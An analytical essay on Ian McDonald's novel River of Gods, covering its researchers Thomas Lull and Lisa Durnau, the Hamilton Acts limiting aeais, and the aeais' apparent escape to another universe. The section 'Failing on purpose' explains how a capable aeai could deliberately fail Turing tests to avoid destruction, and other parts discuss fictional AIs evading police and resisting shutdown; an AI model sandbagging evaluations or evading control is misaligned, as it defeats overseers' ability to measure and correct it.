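# Thomas Lull and Lisa Durnau: the AI researchers in Ian McDonald's River of Gods

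## The novel, its artificial intelligences and the law against them

*River of Gods* is a science fiction novel by Ian McDonald, a British writer who has lived in Northern Ireland since he was five. Simon & Schuster published it in Britain in 2004. It takes place in August 2047, around the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence, in an India that has broken up into about a dozen states. McDonald calls the novel's artificial intelligences "aeais", a phonetic spelling of "AI". They act in soap operas, monitor the weather and cast horoscopes, and the most capable of them are illegal.

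The book won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel and was shortlisted for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award, according to Locus' *Ian McDonald* (2006). Pyr later published an American edition, and McDonald wrote *Cyberabad Days*, a collection of seven more stories about the same future. In March 2020 Gollancz added the novel to SF Masterworks, its series of classic reprints, as Zeno Agency's *Ian McDonald’s RIVER OF GODS is a now a SF Masterwork!* announced.

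Most of the action happens in the state of Bharat, whose capital is Varanasi, the holy city on the Ganges. The monsoon has failed for three years. The rival state of Awadh, governed from Delhi, has dammed the river upstream, and the two states are close to war over the remaining water. In the opening chapter, which Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* reproduces, street traders in Varanasi sell water by the bottle, by the cup and by the sip. Bharat has one very profitable export, a soap opera called *Town and Country*, in which aeais play all the characters. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, McDonald explains that they also play the actors who play the characters, because the gossip about the stars matters as much as the show.

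Thomas Lull, one of two American scientists in the cast, is an AI researcher who fought the legal limits on aeais, lost, and is now hiding in a South Indian village. Lisa Durnau, his former colleague and lover, comes looking for him after examining an ancient sphere inside an asteroid.

### How McDonald built the book

The idea for *River of Gods* came out of a lunch in 1999. Over quite a lot of wine, McDonald, his agent John Parker and his editor John Jarrold were discussing *Kim*, Rudyard Kipling's novel of British India, when McDonald asked why nobody had written a science fiction equivalent. By McDonald's account in Locus, Jarrold told him that the job was his. It seemed to McDonald that the genre had done a lot with China but had overlooked India, just as software and call-centre work was moving to Bangalore. He began saving web pages about it. He was delighted that the call centres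 gave their Indian staff British names and showed them old episodes of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* so that they could chat with customers on hold. The finished book may echo this, since its machines pass for people and the most popular of them work in a soap opera, but McDonald does not draw the connection in the interview.

McDonald researched the novel for about four years and started writing in 2003, after a trip to India that included three days of sailing down the Ganges into Varanasi. For its scale, he went back to John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which had impressed him as a teenager as one of the first science fiction futures that felt lived in. To match the breadth Brunner got from a collage of different media, McDonald used many viewpoint characters, nine or ten depending on how one counts. He told SFFWorld that he had in mind the old Indian story of the blind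 men and the elephant, in which each man feels a different part of the animal and forms a different idea of what it is.

The plot also depends on this arrangement. The book centers on a huge conspiracy, and McDonald thinks conspiracies succeed only if it is very hard for any one person to see all of them. Each character sees part of this one, and the reader puts the parts together. Readers should not expect Lull or Durnau, despite their expertise, to begin with more than their own part, and several characters reach the end of their own stories without ever learning about the larger one. Such a plot takes planning. McDonald, who describes himself as a bit of a control freak, sells a book on a long outline, compiles up to two or three hundred pages of notes, and writes about a dozen pages on each character before he starts.

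### Levels and ceilings

Aeais in the novel have level numbers, which rise with their ability to pass for human. The levels are based on the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. The Hamilton Acts, which are American in origin, ban every aeai above a certain level, though sources disagree on which level.

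Gary Whitehouse, in Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald’s River of Gods*, puts the limit at Level 2.5 and says an aeai at that level can seem human 75 per cent of the time. Vector (2006), the blog of the British Science Fiction Association's journal, gives Level 2.8 and 95 per cent. Shenoy (2016), in *What’ll India look like in 2047?*, gives Level 3.

*The Little Goddess*, McDonald's 2005 novella set in the same future, follows a former child goddess from Nepal who smuggles aeais from Awadh into Bharat on chips inside her skull. Awadh is about to ratify the Hamilton Acts, and her employer, a software breeder named Ashok, has heard that the ban will cover every aeai above 2.5. Bharat will not sign, but as a compromise it bans those above 2.8 and licenses the rest.

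Ashok has only heard a rumour, but the plot makes little sense unless it is true. The first aeai the girl carries for him is a Level 2.6 that casts horoscopes, and he keeps several 2.75s. If Awadh's limit were 2.8, as Vector states, he would not have needed to move any of them. So the Acts set the limit at 2.5, and Bharat makes an exception up to 2.8. Shenoy's Level 3 probably refers to the Generation Three aeais, an illegal class far above both limits.

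The percentages then roughly agree, with 75 per cent at Level 2.5 and either 95 or 99 per cent at Level 2.8. The 99 is Ashok's figure, and he may be exaggerating, since he breeds aeais for a living and is showing off to a possible bride. Even on the lower figure, a 2.5 gives itself away five times as often as a 2.8, in one conversation out of four rather than one out of twenty.

It is less clear that the scale measures intelligence. Ashok describes his horoscope aeai as "not very smart, really" and says that it knows nothing except horoscopes, yet it is above the ceiling. The girl, who follows the politics on the news channels, expects the Acts to outlaw any aeai brighter than a langur monkey, but a langur could not pass as human in three conversations out of four. McDonald may not have worked out the scale in detail, or the lawmakers may be the ones who are confused, which would be realistic.

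### How the ban travels

Reviewers also differ over who made the law. Gavin J. Grant, in BookPage, attributes it to a United Nations decree, while Danny Reviews' *River of Gods* describes control by treaty. The novella is much closer to the treaty account, since in it the United States pressures other countries to ratify its Acts.

The United States applies pressure through trade. Green Man Review mentions the threat of sanctions against countries that hold out. Awadh gets friendlier treatment, and at noon on the day its parliament votes on ratification, two hours after the ten o'clock vote, the prime minister and the American ambassador announce a Most Favored Nation package, which gives Awadh trade terms as good as any other partner's. Grant reports an American fear that aeais will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. Ashok has heard a more religious complaint from the Americans,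 about "the mockery of a human soul". The two objections differ, since a harmless aeai could still be a mockery, but they lead to the same ban.

Bharat cannot easily adopt the ban. Ashok estimates that a quarter of its foreign exchange comes from licensing *Town and Country*, which could not exist without aeais. Bharat also cannot risk antagonising the United States, so it compromises at 2.8. Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!* describes the country as a "final holdout". As other governments adopt the ban, the world's strongest aeais, which have the most to lose, take refuge in Bharat's data-havens, where people can run software that other countries forbid.

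### The Krishna Cops

The officers who enforce the limits are called Krishna Cops. They hunt illegal aeais and the people who keep or carry them. They call destroying an aeai "excommunicating" it. In the novella they line the exits of Varanasi station and scan every passenger off the Delhi train with a palmer, a glove-shaped computer. Their guns can kill both humans and aeais. The girl thinks the whole effort is like trying to hold back the Ganges with one's fingers, and she gets past them through a sewer. A police robot beheads Ashok's Varanasi agent in the street.

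Mr Nandha, the novel's Krishna Cop, is one of its viewpoint characters. He carries a "god gun" that can bring down both men and machines, and he works with his own aeais, named after Hindu gods (Ganesha, Kali, Indra, Saraswati). Shenoy points out that these are more powerful than the aeais he uses them to catch. Bharat therefore allows only the department that destroys strong aeais to use them.

Mark Teppo, in Strange Horizons, calls Mr Nandha the non-believer of the book and finds it ironic that the man who works closest to the gods sees them only as a threat, not as sacred. This seems a little harsh. A policeman who stopped to consider whether his target might be holy would not do his job well, and Nandha's main target, a Generation Three aeai, really is beyond anybody's control.

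### Minds without a place

Strange Horizons puts the Generation Three aeais at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline. It is hard to say what that figure measures, and it is probably best read as meaning "vastly more". The aeais also differ from humans in kind. Each consists of legions of nodes that act together across the global network, so it doesn't live in a single machine or perceive the world from a single point, as a person does.

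That matters a good deal to anyone who wants to excommunicate one. The lesser aeais can fit on a glove computer or a few chips in somebody's head. This makes them easy to smuggle, but an officer with a good enough scanner can also find the whole of one and destroy it. If he destroys a node of a Generation Three, the other nodes presumably carry on.

One of these minds, a Generation Three, turns out to include *Town and Country*, the country's most watched programme, and its entire cast. It uses the soap opera to study the audience and, as Vector explains, to understand how human beings make stories out of their lives.

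### Failing on purpose

Najia Askarzadah, a Swedish-Afghan journalist and another viewpoint character, talks to the soap's biggest star, an aeai. The star tells her that any aeai that can pass a Turing test "is smart enough to know to fail it". Shenoy remarks that Najia misses the importance of this.

The people who drafted the Hamilton Acts should have seen that a Turing test can show that a machine has at least a certain ability, but not that it has no more than that. Suppose an inspector arranges a hundred conversations with an aeai, and the people at the other end take it for human in sixty of them. With the limit at 75 per cent, the aeai is legal. But an aeai of modest ability would score sixty, and so would a far more capable one that deliberately botched forty conversations. The inspector has only the score to go on and cannot tell which kind of aeai it is. Worse, the law gives capable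 aeais a motive to cheat, because the penalty for a high score is destruction. After some years of such testing, the inspectors will have removed the capable aeais that answered honestly and passed the ones that cheated.

The star does overstate the case by saying "any". To pass for human, an aeai has to be good at conversation. To fail on purpose, it must also recognise that it is taking a test, know what would happen to it if it scored well, care about that, and make the mistakes a weaker machine would make. I see no reason why skill at conversation must bring all of that with it. An aeai could presumably talk beautifully and not care whether anyone switched it off.

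 "Some" would be enough to sink the law, though, since a single aeai of the Generation Three class is all it would take.

The Krishna Cops use scanners as well as conversation. A scanner is useful for catching a courier with chips in her skull, but a mind that runs all over the world's network has no courier to stop and offers no obvious candidate to examine. An official who tested the cast of *Town and Country* one by one might find every actor below Level 2.8 and license them all without detecting the larger mind.

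## Thomas Lull: simulated evolution, a lost political fight and withdrawal

Thomas Lull's career is over by August 2047, when the novel opens. He had been a professor, a leading researcher on machine intelligence and Lisa Durnau's mentor. He created Alterre, a computer simulation in which life on Earth evolves along a different course. He then fought the laws restricting aeais and, according to Green Man Review, "apparently" lost. The review places his disappearance four years before the story, in about 2043.

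Lull turns up in a coastal village in Kerala, in south-west India. McDonald told SFFWorld that Lull had "gone native", but a review on the site stupc places him among "the backpacking Western hordes". There he meets Aj, a young woman looking for her biological parents. According to Shenoy, Lull feels compelled to protect her and joins her search.

### What he built

Alterre is certainly Lull's work, but it is less clear whether he also invented the aeais. A reader reviewing the novel on LibraryCat calls him their inventor and "parent". Shenoy calls him a "scientist and inventor" without naming an invention. Green Man Review mentions only his fight over the law.

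The LibraryCat reader is probably wrong, because a technology with as many uses as aeais seldom has a single inventor. The same reader wanted to cut Durnau and Aj from the book and reduce Lull to a bit part, so may not have followed their chapters closely.

The word "parent" may still partly fit Lull. Ashok, the software dealer in *The Little Goddess*, breeds aeais. If "breeds" is literal, people in this future produce at least some aeais by selection instead of writing them line by line. Alterre also works by selection, so Lull's research could lie behind many aeais that he never touched. This is a guess, and it is safer to describe him as an AI researcher whose one known creation is Alterre.

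### How simulated evolution works

Alterre is an example of artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes such as evolution by running them in software. The builder of such a simulation writes the rules of a world, adds something that can copy itself, and lets creatures evolve rather than designing them.

For evolution to start, programs must occasionally make small errors when they copy themselves, so that some copies differ from their parents. Some of these differences must affect how fast a program copies itself or how long it lasts. There must also be too little room for every copy, since otherwise the slow copiers would survive alongside the fast ones.

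Suppose a computer's memory has room for 100 programs. Ninety-nine are ordinary and make one copy of themselves per round. The other is a mutant that a copying error has made shorter, so it finishes sooner and makes two copies per round. After one round there are 198 ordinary programs and 3 mutants, and the computer deletes 101 of the 201 at random to get back to 100. The chance that it deletes all three mutants is about one in eight.

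If the mutants survive, they spread quickly, even though nobody programmed the computer to favor short programs. Each round doubles the ordinary programs and triples the mutants before the deletions, so the ratio of mutants to ordinary programs grows by half. Leaving luck aside, there are about 37 mutants among the 100 programs after ten rounds, 57 after twelve and 97 after twenty.

The American ecologist Thomas Ray ran a much richer version of this in the early 1990s in a system called Tierra. He wrote one self-copying program by hand in the machine language of a simulated computer. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time while mutations altered their code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that they diversified in intriguing ways and that some became parasites.

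Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. The best-known parasites had only 45, because they had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They could do this because all the programs shared one memory.

A 45-instruction program takes a little over half as long to copy as an 80-instruction one, so a parasite would make about two copies per round. But its growth would slow before parasites filled 97 places out of 100, because the three remaining ordinary programs would have to supply the copying code for all 100. How well a program does therefore depends on which other programs are around it, which makes the outcome hard to predict even for the person who wrote the rules.

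Simulated evolution can also produce results other than parasitism. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes self-replicating programs settling into strategies that did not destroy their neighbours, even when they had to get their energy by solving tasks together.

Ray had to supply the first replicator himself, as did the mathematician John von Neumann, who designed a self-reproducing machine on paper decades earlier. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts such designs with Nils Barricelli's early experiments in digital evolution, in which self-copying structures emerged from populations of simpler elements.

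*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a present-day system like Barricelli's. The system starts with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a processor used in many home computers of the 1980s. The programs interact in pairs and mutate, and eventually some of them copy themselves, though nobody wrote them to do so.

The researchers also gave the programs mathematical problems, and the programs evolved the ability to solve them alongside the ability to copy. The pressure to solve problems made the copying code more compact, which left more of the 32 bytes free for the problem. When the researchers penalised long running times, the programs evolved conditional steps that saved energy. When they divided the population into connected niches with different tasks, the programs' solutions to the easy problems helped them evolve solutions to the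 harder ones.

There is no evidence that McDonald modelled Alterre on Tierra. The novel came out in 2004, so it cannot have drawn on an experiment from 2026. The names suggest a link to Tierra, though this could be chance. *Tierra* is Spanish for "earth", Alterre seems to contain the French word for it, and Lull shares a first name with Ray. McDonald told SFFWorld that his influences were Kipling and Brunner.

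He did know the vocabulary, though. In a passage that another LibraryCat reader quotes, Mr Nandha arrives at a factory where a worker has panicked about a djinn. Nandha decides that the thing inside is a "non-material replicator", in the same family as jokes, rumours and nursery rhymes.

Alterre is also far more ambitious than either real system. Tierra's organisms are short programs in a world made of computer memory, while Lull's simulation covers the history of life on a planet. Even if he knew every rule of such a world, he would still have to look inside it to find out what lived there.

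### What he thinks about machine minds

Aj asks Lull, "Have we reached the singularity?" He is startled to hear such an abstruse word from her and asks what she understands by it. *Rich and Dazzling* (couchtomoon, 2015) quotes the exchange. The reviewer had just praised the novel for avoiding the word "singularity", then searched the ebook and found it four times. In the most popular version of the idea, an AI improves itself, the improved AI is better at making improvements, and the cycle soon leads to machine intelligence beyond human understanding and control.

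Later in the same conversation, he answers that he has no doubt Generation Three aeais exist and are as alive and self-aware as he is. But he does not expect them to enslave or destroy humanity, and he thinks the Hamilton Acts are based on the mistaken belief that they will. The Acts treat aeais as competitors for the human ecological niche, but Lull thinks they live in a different environment with different rules, where most of what people might fight over has no meaning.

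One of those rules is that a program can reach another computer only by copying itself there, and the original stays where it was until something deletes it. A person who walks into the next room takes their mind along, but an aeai can be in two places at once, and each move raises the question of what to do with the spare copy. Lull doesn't claim to know what this would do to a sense of self, but he thinks it makes an aeai an alien intelligence, and he doubts that any common scale could measure it against a human one. He would presumably object to Strange Horizons rating the Generation Threes as a multiple of the human baseline.

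In a review for *Prometheus*, the newsletter of a libertarian science fiction society, Anders Monsen (2007) says the theory that aeais will not think like humans comes up throughout the novel. It is a natural view for someone who works on simulated evolution. Programs in Tierra compete with one another because they need the same memory, but they have no reason to compete with animals, which don't use it.

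However, aeais run on hardware and electricity that people own and can switch off, and in 2047 people employ officers to do it. An aeai with no interest in land, food or money could still come into conflict with humans over its survival. Lull could reply that this counts against the Acts, since hunting aeais gives them a new reason to fight. That is a good reply where the Krishna Cops are concerned, but it would not help if aeais came to need more computers and power than people were willing to spare.

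The superior AIs could also harm people through indifference. Monsen says they care about human concerns as much as humans care about ants, and builders pour concrete over ants' nests without any ill will.

Lull's claim that the human and aeai worlds have little to do with each other is too strong, because human lives mean something to at least one aeai. Strange Horizons quotes a late passage in which Najia, the journalist, works out why an aeai showed her the childhood she had suppressed. She attributes it to "genuine, touching" curiosity about something the aeai could believe it had not made up.

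### Protest or evasion

If Lull is right that the Generation Threes are as self-aware as he is, excommunicating one is something like murder. He is one of the few people with the standing to say so, but he withdrew to the seaside four years ago.

The kinder reading is that Lull left in protest, which is supported by the fact that he disappeared after losing the fight over the law. The synopsis from Pyr, the American publisher, lists "a scientist, and a dropout" among the nine main characters. Durnau must be the scientist and Lull the dropout, and people often drop out of things they have come to object to. He would also have had a decent reason to stop work, because under the Acts, research on how to recognise a strong aeai would help people find and destroy one. No reviewer reports that Lull gives this reason, but it would fit his opinions.

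Still, Lull's withdrawal is hard to read as a protest, because a protest normally has an audience. He hides so well that the Americans have to recruit Durnau to find him, and Pyr's synopsis calls him "a man who wants to stay hidden". He also doesn't go to Bharat, more than a thousand miles to the north, whose government could have used an expert on its side.

Monsen describes Lull as "a professor on the run from his past", and Shenoy says he is hiding both himself and his past. Neither mentions principle. Some of that past is private, since it includes Durnau. He also abandoned Alterre, which is still running when the story begins. Durnau notices that something in it is going badly wrong.

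This evidence suggests that evasion is the better explanation, at least for Lull's four years away. He may well have left on principle and then stayed away because it was easier.

How much Lull owed anyone depends partly on what he built. He made Alterre, so he has less to answer for than if he had invented the aeais and then deserted them. But he understands better than most lawmakers how complicated behaviour can arise without a designer, and he left with that knowledge while the argument was still going on. Bharat was still holding out against the Acts four years later.

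In his defence, Lull had already made his case and lost, and nothing suggests that a second attempt would have gone better. It seems harsh to expect a researcher to keep campaigning for the rest of his life. His failure to stay reachable is harder to excuse, because leaving Durnau an address would have taken much less effort.

Lull still cares about the subject and about people. He takes Aj's question seriously and leaves his refuge to look after her. But McDonald describes him as "drawn back into the world", and he returns only because Aj stumbles on him and Durnau then comes to India to find him.

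## Lisa Durnau, the Tabernacle and the discovery of the aeais' plan

Lisa Durnau works at the University of Kansas, but reviewers disagree about her field. Green Man Review calls her a theoretical physicist, a reader on LibraryCat calls her a physicist and biologist, and couchtomoon calls her an AI scientist. These descriptions can be reconciled because she monitors Alterre, Lull's simulation of evolution, and a physicist who does that will spend much of her time on computing and biology. Monsen calls her a "spook for the US government", but she only takes that job during the story.

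Lull was Durnau's mentor and lover before he vanished. Another LibraryCat reader says that both broadly favour advanced aeais, which makes Durnau an odd agent for the country that wrote the Hamilton Acts. The government needs her anyway, because her face has turned up somewhere it should not be.

### Trouble in Alterre

Durnau's first clue comes before she hears anything about space. She notices an apocalyptic crisis building in Alterre.

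An evolving simulated world ought to have disasters of its own, even when the simulation is working properly. Most of the species in Earth's seas died out about 252 million years ago without any outside tampering. But a catastrophe in the simulation could also be caused by something outside it altering the data or taking over the computers.

In principle, Durnau could rerun the crisis, which no one studying a real extinction can do. She would copy Alterre as it stood beforehand and run it on isolated machines with the same random numbers. If the disaster happened again, its cause would lie in Alterre's own rules and history. If it didn't, she would have good reason to suspect an intruder.

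Reviewers don't report that she tries this. A Generation Three aeai would be an obvious suspect, since it runs across the global network and can probably reach any computer that Alterre uses. But that isn't evidence that an aeai is responsible, and at this point Durnau can conclude only that something has gone badly wrong.

### The asteroid that keeps missing

According to a LibraryCat reader, the CIA then takes Durnau out of her ordinary life and sends her into space. Danny Reviews describes law enforcement recruiting her to find Lull but doesn't explain why anyone wants him found.

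An official named Daley Suarez-Martin tells her about Darnley 285, an asteroid on a collision course with Earth. It has been on such a course many times before but has always changed direction before impact. "An unidentified force" is adjusting its orbit to keep it at the same distance from Earth.

To hold a steady distance from Earth, an asteroid needs something to correct its orbit inward when it drifts out and outward when it drifts in, as a thermostat does with temperature. Luck could explain only a single near miss. Sunlight can shift an asteroid's orbit, because the warmed surface gives off heat unevenly and the heat pushes back slightly, but that push is slow and doesn't depend on where Earth is. The Americans can therefore infer a mechanism before anyone looks inside. They can also guess that whoever built it wanted the asteroid to stay within reach of Earth without hitting it.

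Inside is a nearly perfect grey sphere called the Tabernacle, after the tent in which the biblical Israelites housed the presence of God. According to Shenoy, the investigators first thought the sphere was the remnant of a black hole.

That idea was never very promising. An ordinary black hole one metre in radius would have more than a hundred times the mass of Earth. It would have thrown the planets off their orbits, so people could have detected it without going inside an asteroid. A black hole with the mass of a typical asteroid would be far too small to see. The word "remnant" leaves some room for exotic physics, but no known process would make a black hole produce pictures of people, as the sphere does.

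### Four faces

The pictures show four people who are alive in 2047. The Americans recognise Durnau and Lull, who is in hiding. The other two are Aj, the young woman Lull is protecting in India, and Mr Nandha, the Krishna Cop. According to Green Man Review, the government recruits Durnau to find Lull and the two strangers, and to help explain why all four appear in the pictures.

The faces are puzzling because the sphere is so old, though accounts of its age differ. George Reilly, who reviewed the novel on his own site, says the images are seven billion years old, and a LibraryCat reader gives the same age for the asteroid. Some summaries give eight billion. Shenoy describes the sphere as "way older than the known universe".

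Seven billion years has the best support. Shenoy has probably confused the universe with the Solar System, since Green Man Review says that the asteroid is older than the Solar System, which formed about 4.6 billion years ago. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, roughly twice the age of the sphere. Whether the sphere is seven or eight billion years old, the mystery is the same, because it is more than two billion years older than the Sun.

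The faces are much harder to explain than the great age, which alone would be surprising but possible. Meteorites contain a few microscopic grains that formed around other stars before the Sun did.

The makers could not realistically have predicted them, because they would have had to foresee the Sun, the Earth, the whole of evolution and every human couple who led to Lisa Durnau. Predicting her ancestry would be hopeless even by itself. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a single couple can have about 70 trillion genetically different children, without counting the smaller exchanges between chromosomes. The makers would have had to pick the right child in every generation. Durnau should find this especially hard to believe, because she works with a simulation in which life on Earth took a different course.

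The sphere seems unlikely to be a fake, or an old object to which somebody recently added pictures. A forger would have needed to reach the asteroid unnoticed and steer it, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by picturing a missing academic, his former girlfriend, an unknown teenager and a policeman from Varanasi.

The remaining possibility is that the makers had already seen the four faces. Information would then have to travel from 2047 into the distant past, which within a single universe means time travel. *River of Gods* avoids this difficulty by having more than one universe, but Durnau cannot infer that from the sphere alone.

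### Looking for Lull

The sphere sends Durnau a message that Thomas Lull might be able to explain. The American government needs his help, though he fought its laws on aeais, and has to send Durnau, whom he left behind, to find him in India.

The Americans don't keep the discovery secret for long. In Varanasi, somebody hires Shiv, a gangster with large debts, to kidnap and interrogate an American agent. His employer mentions afterwards that the Americans have found something in space and have no idea what it is, but Shiv can't use the information.

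Stupc describes the plot as a story of "AIs and first contact". Shenoy says that the sphere is itself "an AI construct", and the girl travelling with Lull gives the scientists a way to connect the two subjects. At this stage Durnau still has reason to think of them as separate, because the sphere looks like the work of aliens and the aeais are an earthly problem for the police.

### What Aj can do

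Aj, whose full name Shenoy gives as Ajmera Rao, knows things about strangers that they have not told her, and seems to see their pasts and futures. Lull could explain some of this without machines, since fortune-tellers can work out a fair amount by watching faces and guessing.

When a robot army threatens them, Aj raises a hand and it stops. He cannot explain this as skill at reading people, because a combat robot has to receive and accept a command to stop. Aj must have some way to command military machines without a visible device.

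This makes her other abilities look less supernatural. In 2047 even the poorest people carry networked devices, and aeais run cars, heating and medical equipment. Someone who could search all the records these systems produce would know a stranger's past at a glance and could make good guesses about their future. Presumably unlike real visions, these guesses would sometimes be wrong.

Monsen says that Aj communicates with the AIs, and Strange Horizons describes a "whispering data flow" that haunts her. She is looking for her biological parents. The best explanation is that she is a human whom the aeais have joined to themselves. It is harder to tell how much of her is aeai, because she would appear to have the same powers whether an aeai was advising her or doing some of her thinking.

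It is easier to see why aeais would want such a person, since they have no bodies and no single point of view. Through Aj they could learn what it is like to be in one place, to be hungry, and to have to ask a stranger for help. She could also represent them to people, who would meet her as a girl before they thought of her as a machine.

### Ray Power and its backer

The most important machine in the plot belongs to Ray Power, one of India's largest energy companies, and neither scientist has access to it at first. The company's head, Ranjit Ray, gives up business to become a wandering holy man and divides the company among his three sons. Vishram, the youngest, is trying to make a living as a stand-up comic in Scotland. He has no obvious qualifications for running research and development, but he comes home and finds he is in charge of it.

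His division is working on zero-point energy. According to quantum mechanics, a physical system cannot be completely still, even in its lowest state. A vibration of frequency *f* always has an energy of at least ½*hf*, where *h* is Planck's constant. This energy is real, but it cannot be extracted, because extracting energy from a system leaves it in a lower state, and there is no state below the lowest one.

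In the novel, the energy comes from other universes. If the lowest energy state in another universe were higher than the lowest in ours, energy could flow through an opening between them, as water runs downhill from a reservoir. There is no evidence that anyone could make such an opening. The idea works well in the novel because it means a power company owns a way into another universe.

Ranjit Ray built a particle collider for the work with help from Odeco, a secretive investment firm. One LibraryCat reader says Odeco has "fingers in a lot of very interesting pies" and wonders whether it is manipulating the whole cast. Monsen writes that Vishram makes a bargain with "a cybergod, or cyberdevil".

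These two facts suggest that Odeco's money serves the aeais. The aeais can think faster than any physicist, but they need a company to pour concrete and take delivery of magnets. That company needs an investor, and people will be less alarmed if the investor appears to be human. The aeais have more use for the opening than for a share of the electricity sales, which an ordinary backer would want.

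### The way out

Most reviewers avoid giving away the ending. Monsen comes closest, remarking that the novel frees its AIs "from the bonds of electricity" in the same way as Justina Robson's earlier AI novel, *Silver Screen*. Strange Horizons says that the gods are seeking "their own salvation". Given these remarks and the collider, the aeais almost certainly aim to leave this universe for another one.

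The aeais have good reason to leave this universe. The Krishna Cops destroy them with electromagnetic pulses, which burn out the electronics running their copies. Copying themselves to another data-haven would only delay the problem, but there would be no police in a universe without people.

It would also explain how the Tabernacle can be seven billion years old and contain pictures of people from 2047. Time in another universe need not match time in this one, so aeais that left in August 2047 could remember four people they had known and send an object with their pictures back through an opening that came out seven billion years ago. On this reading, the "different world" that sends the decoded message in Pyr's synopsis is a place where software written on Earth has gone to live.

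Late in the book, the journalist Najia Askarzadah remembers a fairy tale about realms nested inside one another, each bigger than the one around it. The innermost door is smaller than a mustard seed and has whole universes behind it. Green Man Review quotes the passage as a picture of many universes. The image suits the collider well because a collider works on a tiny scale and the aeais need a great deal of room.

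The faces bring Durnau to India, her arrival helps to bring the four people together, and the aeais know whose faces to send because the four came together. The loop is consistent but awkward, because it has no beginning. If there is only one history, the Americans have had proof from the start that some aeais will escape, because some had to survive to make the sphere.

Green Man Review also mentions the idea that every choice creates a new universe. In that case, the sphere could have come from a history in which Durnau reached India for another reason. This would remove the loop, but the sphere would no longer prove that the escape succeeds, since an escape in one history does not guarantee one in the others.

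### What the aeais tell Najia

Durnau and Lull can work out a good deal from the sphere and from Aj, but they understand much less about what the aeais want from human beings. Najia learns more about this than they do, mainly because an aeai decides to show her.

She doesn't start out investigating aeais. N. K. Jivanjee, a Hindu nationalist politician, feeds her information that helps to ruin Shaheen Badoor Khan, the prime minister's adviser, over his relationship with Tal, a set designer on *Town and Country*. The prime minister is then assassinated, and the government falls. The LibraryCat reader who suspects Odeco of secretly directing events also suspects Jivanjee. Both may be working for the aeais, since a Generation Three runs the soap opera where Tal works, though it is not obvious why aeais would want to bring down the government that shelters them.

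During an early interview, an aeai tells Najia that it is made of memory and asks how that differs from what she is. Later, she decides that an aeai confronted her with her suppressed childhood because it wanted "the drama of the real", not as "a ploy for time".

Najia may be too generous. She is interpreting the motives of a mind that knows a great deal about telling people stories and that chose what to show her. Her first suspicion, that the aeai was playing for time, also matters because it would have a reason to do so only if something were about to happen. An escape through Ray Power's collider would be a very good candidate.

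### Nandha and Aj

Mr Nandha gets closer to the Generation Three than anybody else in the police, but he learns the least about its purpose. He is trying to find where it is running so that he can destroy it. If it is about to leave the universe for good, he doesn't need to destroy it, but that possibility comes up in Vishram's part of the story, not his.

He is also the strangest of the four choices on the sphere. Durnau and Lull know each other, and Lull knows Aj. Nandha's only obvious connection to Aj is that he hunts beings like her. His gun works on both humans and machines, so her human body would not protect her.

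Aj probably does not survive. Strange Horizons says that some of the storylines end "tragically and abruptly", and a LibraryCat reader objects to an "unwarranted death" in the main cast. Neither names the victim, but few of the characters have an enemy as dangerous as Nandha is to Aj. If he does kill her, the four pictures the aeais sent back make sense as a record of her death. They would show Aj, the man who tried to protect her, the woman who came to find them both and the policeman who shot her.

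The fate of the aeais is not quite settled either. The sphere implies that at least one of them escaped, but another LibraryCat reader complains that McDonald doesn't make clear what happened to one of his gods.

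## How convincing the portrait of the two researchers is

Lull, the nearest thing the novel has to an authority on aeais, tells Aj that they are alien intelligences. Monsen thinks the aeais McDonald wrote are not alien. He complains that the characters keep saying aeais will not think like humans, but the aeais keep acting like humans, or like the gods and monsters of mythology, which people invented and gave human emotions. As he reads the ending, the aeais begin as slaves, come to see themselves as self-created, and decide that human constraints do not apply to them.

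If he is right, a leading researcher is wrong about the central fact of his own field, and no other character notices because McDonald hasn't noticed.

### Whether the aeais act like people

Monsen's example does resemble mythology. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan tells the other rebel angels that they were "self-begot", and he too concludes that he owes his maker nothing. Satan is wrong, but a Generation Three aeai that said the same might be roughly right. Thomas Ray wrote only the first program in Tierra, and the parasites arose from it through copying errors. If the strongest aeais arose in a similar way, they could call themselves self-created without the wounded pride behind Satan's claim.

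The wish to survive is not especially human either. An aeai that cared only about forecasting the monsoon would have a reason to escape the Krishna Cops even if it did not fear death, because it could not forecast anything after they destroyed it.

The aeais' interest in people is harder to judge. In the early interview that Strange Horizons quotes, an aeai avatar tells Najia that it is made of memory and asks how she is different. This seems to favour Monsen, since the aeai is arguing that they are alike. But unlike hers, its memory can be copied exactly. Two copies would share a past up to the moment of copying, and each could correctly call that past its own.

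Later an aeai shows Najia the childhood she had suppressed, because it is curious about something it could believe it had not made up. People rarely need to look for such things, because they encounter them all day. A mind that generates a soap opera, its actors and the gossip about those actors might well run short of them. This is probably the strangest motive in the book, and Monsen doesn't discuss it. He also weakens his own case when he compares the aeais' indifference to people with people's indifference to ants, since the gods of mythology rarely leave people alone.

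McDonald's defenders could add that the aeais seem more human than they are because of where people meet them. The soap stars have to be convincing, and an aeai that wants to talk to a journalist needs a face and a language she knows. This is reasonable, but it could excuse almost anything. If every human-looking act counts as a mask, no scene could support Monsen. It doesn't help Lull much either, because he would see the same mask as everybody else.

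It helps Lull that most of his claims are negative. He doesn't claim to know what aeais want, and his training wouldn't tell him, just as studying how birds evolved doesn't tell someone what a particular crow wants. His prediction that aeais will not enslave or destroy humanity also holds up, if they really do leave for another universe instead of taking over this one.

McDonald avoids some of the more common faults of AI stories. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts complained about humanoid robots that either serve people or try to exterminate them, mentioning *The Terminator* most often. They also noticed that the programmers in such stories tend to be invisible. McDonald's aeais mostly have no bodies, and he makes two researchers prominent characters. However, the program that Lull is known to have written is Alterre, and the novel doesn't show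 who programmed the Generation Threes, if anyone did.

### Two Americans in India

Bharat shelters the strongest aeais in the world, but the novel's two AI scientists are both American. couchtomoon complains that "technology happens to India, but not the other way around", a criticism that covers the two scientists without singling them out.

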